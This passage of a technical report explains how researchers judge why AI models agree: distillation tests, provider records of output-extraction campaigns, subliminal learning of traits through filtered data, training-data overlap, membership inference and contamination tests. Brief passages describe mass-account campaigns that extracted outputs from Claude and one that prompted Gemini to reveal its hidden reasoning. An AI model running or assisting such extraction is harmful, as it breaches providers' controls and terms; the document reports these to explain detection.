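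For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The character gap was 0.94, more than ten times the gap for the known students of o1. The evidence isn't stronger in the same proportion, because the reference was an earlier and much smaller DeepSeek model, and general progress in handling symbols could have widened the gap without any training on o1's outputs.

The result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B depends heavily on the reference model. The character gap was 0.83 when the reference was GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 0.32 when it was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. But if R1 had learned from o1, and OpenAI had also used o1 to train GPT-OSS, then R1 and GPT-OSS would resemble each other because they shared a teacher. o1 itself ranked low, but that doesn't rule this out, because its full reasoning is hidden. Rawat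 and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

### Training models for comparison

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained what they call shadow models to measure what independence would look like. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B, and another 50 on reference answers that were not from Qwen. Each copy trained on a random half of the same 500 questions.

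The test measures how well each model predicts Qwen's reasoning on every question. For a suspect model, it then calculates a log likelihood ratio,

λ = log [P(suspect's result | distilled shadows) / P(suspect's result | independent shadows)],

and adds up λ over all the questions. If there are M independent shadows, and n of them have a total at least as high as the suspect's, the p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (M + 1).

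With 50 independent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999.

Results on single questions overlapped heavily between distilled and independent models, with an AUC of 0.67, but totals over all 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. Training on a paraphrase of Qwen's reasoning weakened the signal, especially when a different model wrote the paraphrase, but the test still flagged every model trained this way at the 5% level.

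Perfect separation was easier to achieve here than it would be in practice. Chen and Du acknowledge that they assumed the suspect had trained on the test questions and in the same way as the shadows, and that training a pool of shadows to match a leading model would be expensive. Neither group of shadows included students of a different teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can tell Qwen's students from, say, DeepSeek's. The reference-based test compares teachers directly, but without independent shadows for comparison, its threshold for "no teacher" is hard to set.

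Chen and Du suggest taking the test questions from a provider's records of what the suspected developer asked. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could help check whether those questions were used in training. It relies on student models producing words with near-certainty more often when they answer questions they trained on. The method reached an AUC of 0.918 on one 32-billion-parameter student, though it can't identify the teacher.

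A provider can also watermark its outputs in advance by adding a slight statistical preference for certain tokens, which models trained on those outputs inherit. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to detect this preference in a suspect model's text, but notes that further training on unwatermarked data can weaken the signal.

### What providers' records can show

Behavioural tests can suggest that one model learned from another, but they can't show who collected the outputs or how. Companies that sell access to their models have records of this collection. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

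Anthropic's evidence includes IP addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

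Records can also reveal influence that a test based on wording might miss. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can be used as scores for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could learn Claude's judgements about what makes a good answer without imitating Claude's text.

OpenAI and Google made similar reports the same month. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The Sunday Guardian, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs and had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google did not name the developer responsible.

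These records are strong evidence that someone collected outputs, but weaker evidence that a model was trained on them, because a developer could use the answers for evaluation or not use them at all. In its statement, Anthropic also describes its records without publishing them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. No provider's records would show that a developer had downloaded a public dataset of Claude's answers.

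In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, although EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot later that month.

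*Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the accused companies had not responded by late July. China's commerce ministry responded in September, calling the US claims groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), some researchers outside government were also sceptical, citing a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled that particular model. This is compatible with Anthropic's records, which concern requests that Moonshot sent months before Kimi K3 came out.

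### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it generate lists of numbers. After filtering out any explicit reference to the animal, they fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when teacher and student had started from different random weights.

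A short calculation shows why a shared start would help. Suppose that giving the teacher its preference changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on number prompts then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same J. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

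Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Learning the numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, and the preference can come along with them. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so nothing guarantees that it will move the same way.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two later studies of how the data carries the preference. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Blank and colleagues found that the student learns to add a consistent pattern to its internal activity, similar to the one the teacher's instructions produce.

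Researchers disagree about whether a student must have the same starting weights as its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it must, because the link between an animal and a set of numbers is essentially arbitrary and varies with the starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference, then counted how often a student of a teacher that preferred an animal gave that animal a higher probability than any control did.

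| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and documents | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

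Every row shows more successes than chance would produce, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The median rise between unrelated models was small, and the medians overstate the effect in an average run because they cover only the runs that beat every control. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

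Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number at the start of a list. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, these random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. For OLMo, they produced 5% to 36%.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models of a teacher model with a favourite colour sometimes came to favour a related colour instead. A test that counts only exact matches between teacher and student would miss this influence.

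### Why filtering is not enough

A developer might try to remove a teacher's influence by deleting every example that shows the unwanted trait. This can fail because the remaining examples may still transmit the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. The problem is greatest when the teacher and student share a base model, as when a developer fine-tunes Llama on the outputs of another Llama-based assistant.

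Some student models learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, with or without its finished text. The teacher can then pass on a preference for bears through the probability it gives to "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from this part of the training, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear between copies of the same model. Excluding words also requires knowing which trait to look for.

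The same problem affects attempts to explain why models agree. If researchers retrained OLMo 3.1 without the 395 fine-tuning examples that contain "serendipity" and the model still favoured the word, the preference could still have come from its teachers, because the same teachers may have written many of the remaining examples. Nobody has shown that a preference for a word spreads in OLMo through examples that don't contain it, but ruling this out would require replacing all of a teacher's outputs.

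Replacing one teacher model's outputs can mean training on another's. Ai2 rebuilt three existing kinds of training data for its Olmo 3 using Qwen models, because their licences are more permissive than those of the original teachers, such as Llama. This made Olmo 3 less dependent on Llama but gave it more in common with the many other models that learn from Qwen.

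## Estimating how much training data the models share

Two models with separate weights and teachers can still agree because they learned from the same text. Most developers gather whatever they can from the public web, so their training sets almost certainly overlap. How much the overlap matters depends on what the sets share, which can be documents, claims or statistics.

Document overlap means both training sets contain the same or nearly the same page. Claim overlap means they contain different pages that state the same thing, such as two newspapers' accounts of one press release. Statistical overlap means they use words in similar proportions and combinations, as two random samples of English news would even if no story appeared in both. Any of these could lead two models to describe time as a river. Deleting every shared page from one training set would end the document overlap but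 might leave the claim and statistical overlap almost unchanged.

| Method | What it needs | Document overlap | Claim overlap | Statistical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for a phrase | Both training sets | Yes, if the wording is the same | Only for claims with a fixed wording | No |
| Near-duplicate detection | Both training sets | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing word frequencies | Both training sets | No | No | Yes, roughly |
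| Membership inference on one text | The models | Weakly | No | Can mistake it for document overlap |
| Dataset inference on a collection | The models and unseen text of the same kind | Yes | No | No |
| Testing for a benchmark's published order | The models | Yes, if the benchmark appeared several times | No | No |
| Newly written questions | The models | Rules out copies of the questions | No | No |

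### Searching open training sets

Some developers publish their training text, and *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count how often any phrase appears in it. The engine treats the whole corpus as one string of tokens and lists every position in it, sorted by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and the engine finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for the five trillion tokens that the engine covers.

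*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to link a model's output to its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the steps with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. Starting at each word, the program looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts runs that would cut a word in half, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. One run it found was "Born on March 30, 1968, in". Someone comparing two open models could trace a shared answer through both training sets. If a distinctive sentence occurs in only one set, the models can't both have copied it from a shared page.

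Small changes in wording can defeat this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It did well on seven-token pieces, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a competing method because each new name broke the match into short fragments that occur in many programs.

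Infini-gram can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases at once, such as "Celine Dion" and "1968". This finds some reworded versions of a claim, as long as the names and numbers stay the same, but it also returns documents where the phrases are unrelated.

### Finding near-copies

Web pages often differ only in a date, a name or an advertisement. The usual method for finding such near-copies, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping strings. If A and B are the sets of strings from two documents, their similarity is

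J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Calculating J for every pair of documents in a corpus would take too long, so a program assigns each distinct string a fixed random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because each string in their combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number and a share J of those strings occur in both documents.

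Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, used strings of 25 characters and repeated the random numbering 128 times, in eight groups of 16. They treated two documents as near-copies if all 16 numbers matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J¹⁶)⁸.

The chance of a match is 99% when J is 0.95, 46% when it is 0.85 and 3% when it is 0.7. A journalist's rewrite of a press release that keeps the facts but few of the original's 25-character strings would almost never count as a match.

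Developers now routinely rewrite text when preparing training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, an open corpus, are a model's rephrasings of other text. The researchers didn't try to remove benchmark questions from it, because matching short sequences of words can't detect rephrased text. A model trained on the rephrasings and another trained on the original pages could share many claims even if a search found almost no documents in common.

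### How much public corpora overlap

Much of the overlap comes from a single archive of web pages, Common Crawl. *Dated Data* (2024) describes how three well-known corpora drew on it. C4 is a filtered version of one crawl from April 2019. The Pile includes random parts of crawls made between 2013 and 2020, and RefinedWeb covers 2008 to early 2023.

Overlap is largest when one corpus contains another. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that half of RedPajama's distinct documents come from C4. Half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, are also in the Pile, the training data for the Pythia models.

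Corpora filtered differently from the same archive share much less. Tokpanov and colleagues looked for near-copies across DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and two other English corpora, and removed 13% of all documents. DCLM lost 13% of its tokens because a broad version of FineWeb-Edu had similar pages. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, overlaps even less with existing German corpora. Only 5% of its web pages and 9% of its PDFs have a possible match in any of them.

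An overlap percentage also depends on which corpus it is a percentage of. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), 58% of the Tamil text in C4 has near-copies in CulturaX, a larger multilingual corpus, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text has near-copies in C4. A model trained on C4 would therefore share most of its Tamil training data with a model trained on CulturaX, but the shared text would be a small part of the second model's Tamil data.

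An estimate of overlap can depend more on how researchers match documents than on what the corpora contain. mC4-en should contain all of C4 and is about ten times as large, yet Elazar and colleagues found that C4's documents made up only 0.04% of it. One likely reason is that the two projects cleaned each page differently. *FinGPT* (2023) found such differences between two Finnish corpora taken from Common Crawl. On pages with the same web address, 73% of the five-token sequences in one version also occurred in the other. An exact comparison of whole documents would not have matched most of those pages.

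### Different documents with the same statistics

Two corpora with few pages in common may still teach models much the same thing. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measure how closely a training corpus matches a benchmark by

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, P(w) is the share in the training corpus, and a lower result means a closer match. If a benchmark used only "river" and "thief", equally often, a corpus that also used them equally would score 1 bit. A corpus made up of 90% "river" and 10% "thief" would score 1.74. The same formula could compare two training corpora.

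The researchers drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three corpora and trained a small model from scratch on each. Subsets of the same corpus had almost identical scores, and the models trained on them differed little in accuracy. Two random subsets of C4 this size would share only about one document in 20. The result suggests that replacing shared documents with others from the same source might change very little, although equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

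Changing the statistics did affect accuracy. When the researchers kept only the DCLM documents whose vocabulary best matched seven benchmarks, accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the score. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The measure is crude because it ignores context, as Parikh's word-frequency test does, and it failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar and arithmetic.

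### A case where overlap was not the explanation

People slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists use a language model's surprisal at each word to predict reading times. Larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones. Some researchers suspected that the training data included the texts used in the reading experiments, such as newspaper editorials and chapters of an Agatha Christie novel, and that larger models had memorised them.

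*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) first measured overlap by finding the longest run of tokens in each passage from five collections of reading texts that also occurred in the Pile or OpenWebText. Only one collection had passages that appeared in full in both corpora, and most of these appeared fewer than ten times in each. In the other four collections, the longest shared runs were short compared with the passages.

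The researchers then trained models of three sizes on 20.9 billion tokens from the Pile that shared no run longer than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times worse than the smaller ones on all five collections. When they fine-tuned the models on the reading texts, the effect became stronger. Heavy overlap could therefore have exaggerated the effect, but it isn't necessary for the effect to occur.

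The filtered training data might still have included summaries of the novel, and it certainly included similar English prose. The experiment therefore rules out document overlap as the cause, but not claim or statistical overlap. It is still a good example of how to study agreement, because it involved measuring overlap on the texts in question and then testing whether removing that overlap made a difference.

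### Membership inference on closed models

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, on the assumption that loss is lower for text the model trained on. Because some texts are easy for any model to predict, testers often subtract a reference model's loss on the same text, as Rawat and colleagues did when looking for distillation.

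*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five methods of detecting whether a passage was in a model's training data. It used Pythia models, whose training text is public. The methods had to distinguish passages in the Pile's training set from passages that its creators had held out. On the Pile as a whole, the best method reached an AUC of 0.56 for the largest model (guessing gives 0.5). Results were above 0.6 only for computer code from GitHub.

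They found several reasons for this. Developers usually show a model each document about once, among billions of others, so a single document leaves little trace. Held-out text also overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data. A good reference model is also hard to find. It should have trained on the same kind of text but on different documents, and developers who collect web text separately end up with many of the same pages. Two models that share a lot of training data are therefore poor references for each other, so the method is weakest in the cases an investigator most needs to detect.

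Earlier studies of methods for detecting training text had reported an AUC of about 0.7 or higher. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed why such results can mislead. One well-known test used Wikipedia passages from before 2023 as training text and later passages as unseen text. Maini and colleagues replaced the older passages with others from the same period that the models had not trained on. The method still reached an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the text. An investigator who made this mistake with two models would conclude that they had trained on the same pages, even if their training data only covered the same years.

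*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the method could work with almost unlimited effort. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models on random halves of collections drawn from C4, so about half of the models had trained on any given document. They could then compare the suspect model's loss on that document with the losses of models that had trained on it and models that had not, as Chen and Du did with their shadow models. Each test used 128 reference models.

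For models trained once through their data, the AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. When a small model saw half as much text twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider could not train even one reference model on the scale of a leading commercial system and would have to use weaker methods, which are unlikely to do better on documents that appeared only once.

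### Testing a whole collection

A signal too weak to use on one text can be clear across a thousand. In an invented example, a score is slightly higher on average for texts in the training data, by d standard deviations, and the scores follow a bell curve. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of 0.18. With n suspected texts and n unseen texts, the difference between the two averages is

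z = d × √(n/2)

standard errors. For 1,000 texts of each kind, z is about 4, and the p-value is below 0.0001. If the AUC were 0.51, z would be only 0.8, so aggregation can't rescue a score with almost no signal.

Maini and colleagues call this approach dataset inference. They calculate many membership scores for each text, use half of the texts to learn which scores are informative, and test the combined score on the other half. On Pythia models, about 1,000 texts were enough to distinguish training text from held-out text in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. When they compared two sets of held-out text, all the p-values were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would wrongly flag about one in ten collections that a model hadn't trained on, so anyone testing many collections would need a lower one. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) likewise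 argue that membership inference works on language models only when the test combines several documents.

The unseen texts have to match the suspected ones in everything except whether the model trained on them. A newspaper could use unpublished drafts by the same reporters. But *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of the suspected texts may no longer be available to produce more. The test also needs the model's loss, which many companies don't reveal. If these conditions hold for two closed models, the newspaper can test whether both trained on its archive, but not whether they share training data from the rest of the web.

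### Benchmark questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when a training set contains a benchmark's questions or answers. Contamination can make models agree because they have memorised the same answers, possibly including mistakes in the answer key.

Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for documents that contained both parts of a question's text, ignoring the answer. RedPajama contained every item in COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, while C4 contained 0.6% of them. For the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to, the share of items found ranged from 29% in C4 to 58% in RedPajama. Two models trained on different corpora may therefore have seen many of the same questions, though not necessarily with the answers.

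Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that works without access to the training data. The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark is no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model that memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in random shuffles. The p-value comes from the rank of the published order, as in the shuffling test for shared weights.

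Suppose a benchmark has six questions and the tester shuffles their order 19 times. The published order has a log probability of −410, and the shuffled orders range from −418 to −412. The published order ranks first of 20, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. If two shuffled orders had scored higher, p would be 3/20, or 0.15.

Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks, which lets them reach much lower p-values without a huge number of shuffles. They shuffle the questions within each block and compare the log probability of the published order with the average for the shuffled versions. If the difference averages 0.8 across 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.28. The average is then 2.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

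To check the test, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks. For benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared only once, and it became reliable at around four copies. It also detects only word-for-word copies, so it would miss a paraphrased benchmark or the encyclopedia article a question was based on.

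Results on public models conflict. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination when they tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Pythia on eight benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and found evidence of contamination (p < 0.001) on several of them for the assistant versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. If the *MEGAVERSE* results are right, agreement between these three models on those benchmarks is poor evidence of independent ability.

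A benchmark whose order isn't arbitrary, for example because its questions are numbered, could produce the same result without contamination. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's files, and they used a model trained only on medical papers as a control. In the MEGAVERSE study, the base version of Gemma showed no contamination, which suggests that question order alone did not cause the positive results, although this was only one model.

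### Questions written after training

Researchers can avoid contamination by writing new questions after all the models are released. If two models share as many wrong answers on the new questions as on an old benchmark of the same difficulty, memorised copies of the benchmark can't explain the agreement, but the models may still have learned those answers from the same older pages.

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found signs of this problem in models that forecast numbers over time, such as electricity use or website visits. They compared six pretrained models with seven other methods on data from 2026, after every model had been released. The pretrained models' largest advantage was on visits to Wikipedia pages, with 28% lower error on weekly data than the best classical method. Older records of Wikipedia visits made up most of the training data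 for one of the models, Google's TimesFM.

Wikipedia traffic might suit pretrained models in general, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ranked the six models against each other on the same series. TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks ahead of Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 ahead on everything else. The difference is modest, and they call it an association. It is consistent with a model learning how Wikipedia traffic behaves from years of examples and applying that knowledge to data that didn't exist during its training.

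Language models might well do the same. A new exam question on contract law may test a rule that thousands of older pages explain, some of them with the same misunderstanding. New questions rule out copies of the test, but they don't rule out claim overlap or statistical overlap unless the subject is also new to the models.

### Why a shared document may not be the cause

Suppose both training sets contain a page that gives an unusual wrong date for an event, and both models give that date. The page is a plausible cause, but the models might also have learned the date from other pages or from a teacher model, or confused the event with a similar one. Large training sets contain so much text that a search will often find a page that matches a given answer.

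To test whether finding a wrong answer on a page in both training sets is evidence that the page caused the models to agree, an investigator could search both sets for all of one model's wrong answers, then compare those the other model repeats with those it doesn't. Suppose such pages exist for 60% of the repeated answers and 55% of the others. Finding a page is then only 1.09 times as likely when the models agree, which is almost no evidence. With 60% and 10%, the ratio would be 6. Even that wouldn't prove that the pages caused the agreement, because a mistake that is easy for writers to make may also be easy for models that never trained on those pages.

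Data attribution addresses the cause directly by estimating how a model's answer would change if a document were missing from its training data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the same data and recorded each one's output for a given test image. They then fitted the formula

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training images in subset S. The weight θᵢ estimates how much including image i moves the output. With a set of 50,000 small images, the formula's predictions for new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong.

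If researchers could do this for two developers' language models, they could see whether the same documents lead both models to the same answer, and predict whether the models would still agree without those documents. But Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the images, which was possible because each took 17 seconds on one chip. No one could pretrain a large language model that many times.

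Repeated claims cause a further difficulty. Suppose a model learns a fact if it sees at least one of k documents that state it, and each document has a 50% chance of being in a training subset. Adding one document changes the result only if the other k − 1 are all missing, so its weight is

0.5^(k−1).

When any one of several documents is enough to teach a model a fact, each document's weight is the probability that a random training subset omits all the others. If the subsets contain half the data, the weight is 0.5 for two documents but only 0.002 for ten. Each of the ten would look irrelevant, even though removing all of them would remove the fact. Subsets containing a tenth of the data raise the weight for ten documents to 0.9⁹, or 0.39, but models trained on so little data may behave differently. For a fact that appears on thousands of pages, it makes more sense to estimate one weight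 for the whole group.

Attribution is most practical for small models and for fine-tuning. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method that takes less compute and tests it on a language model called mT5. The researchers fine-tuned mT5 on a set of abstracts, picked out facts that it got right only afterwards, and checked whether the method could find the abstracts stating each fact. This is an imperfect check on causes, because the model did not necessarily learn a fact from the abstracts that state it.

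The same approach might work for OLMo 3.1's frequent use of the word "serendipity". Researchers could treat the fine-tuning examples that contain the word as one group, sort the other examples into groups by source, and fine-tune the base model on several dozen random combinations of these groups. For pretraining data, even a few dozen runs are affordable only with small models, so retraining on two or three separate datasets is usually more practical.

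## Changing the training and seeing whether agreement survives

Two developers' models differ in many ways at once, so comparing the finished models can't show which shared input made them agree. Retraining lets a researcher control what differs. The simplest experiment is to train one pair of models that share a particular input and another pair that don't, keep everything else the same, and measure agreement in each pair. Any agreement above the baseline in the second pair is convergence that didn't depend on sharing that input.

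The result applies only to the input that changed, and every design leaves the two models with something in common.

| What the researcher changes | What the models no longer share | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights and the order of the data | Every document, the architecture and the objective |
| Sample from one source | Documents | The source's statistics and most of its claims |
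| Source | Most documents and some statistics | The language, the period and many claims |
| Period, language or culture | Most wording and many claims | Older ideas and the facts of the world |
| Architecture or objective | The design of the model or its training task | All the data |

For reasons of cost, most of these experiments use small models.

### Different seeds, same text

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training text. Two models that differ only in their seeds have learned from the same documents, so their rate of agreement is a practical ceiling for the other comparisons. Suppose they give the same open-ended answer 60% of the time, and two models trained on different text do so 55% of the time. The different text then accounts for only five of the second pair's 45 points of disagreement, because models trained on the same text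 already disagree 40% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart such models are at each point in training. They used five seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared the models' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

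Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the two models' probabilities for token w. Identical predictions score 0. If one model gives "river" 0.8 and "thief" 0.2, its divergence is 0.09 from a model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.83 from a model that gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

Until about step 16, the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is and became very similar. They then began to use context, and until about step 2,000 they moved sharply apart, even though all of them kept getting better at predicting text. After that, they slowly became more similar again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never did and finished about as far apart as they had started. That gap is small, because untrained models make nearly the same predictions.

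Reconvergence was also uneven. Models came to agree on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare words than they started. If this holds for larger models, training on the same documents is a less reliable way to produce a rare shared answer than one might assume. Such an answer would then be somewhat stronger evidence for shared weights or a shared teacher over shared documents.

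One of the five seeds may have distorted the result for the largest size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the 410-million-parameter training run with seed 3 failed, and Fehlauer and colleagues list seed 3 among those they used. A seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, and the 2026 study also uses models that vary only one of these. Neither made much difference to which kinds of text influenced the model at each stage, though data order may matter slightly more.

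In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab report a similar trend in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The models differed in starting weights, data order or data subset, and their outputs grew more alike as training went on.

Models with different seeds can also agree with each other more closely than with their own training text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia models with a simple count,

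(times the word follows the context) / (times the context occurs).

Suppose "time is a" occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "river" six times and "thief" four times. A model that fitted the text perfectly would give "river" a probability of 0.60. If two models with different seeds give it 0.75 and 0.78, they are much closer to each other than to the data. Izzo found this pattern, on average, in the two larger model sizes compared, but the models with 70 million parameters differed more from each other than from the data.

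The architecture and training method may be causing the larger models to depart from the data in the same ways. But ten occurrences are too few to measure a rate well, and both models may have compensated in the same sensible way, by learning from similar phrases.

### Separate samples from one source

If a researcher splits a collection in two and trains a model on each half, the models share no documents. The clearest results come from image generators called diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Two such models can start from the same noise, so their pictures are easy to compare.

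In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of faces, after filtering out duplicates. With up to 100 images each, the models memorised their training images and produced near-copies. With 100,000 each, the two models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in either training set.

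Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found a simple reason for much of this agreement. They trained two architectures on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four models produced similar pictures from the same noise. The researchers then made pictures without a neural network, using a formula that is approximately

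picture = μ + Σ^(1/2) z,

where μ is the average training image, Σ records how the pixels vary together, and z is the starting noise. For a single pixel, this is the average brightness plus z standard deviations. If the two sets have averages of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a z of 1 gives 0.70 and 0.71. The formula produced almost the same pictures for both sets of faces, and they looked much like the networks' pictures.

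To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues divided the training images into two sets with different averages or amounts of variation. Models trained on these sets agreed much less. In the one-pixel example, putting the darker images in one set might give averages of 0.35 and 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the same noise would give 0.47 and 0.77. The two models shared no images in either version of the experiment, so shared statistics must have produced much of the original agreement. They don't explain all the details, because real networks differed much more than the formula predicts.

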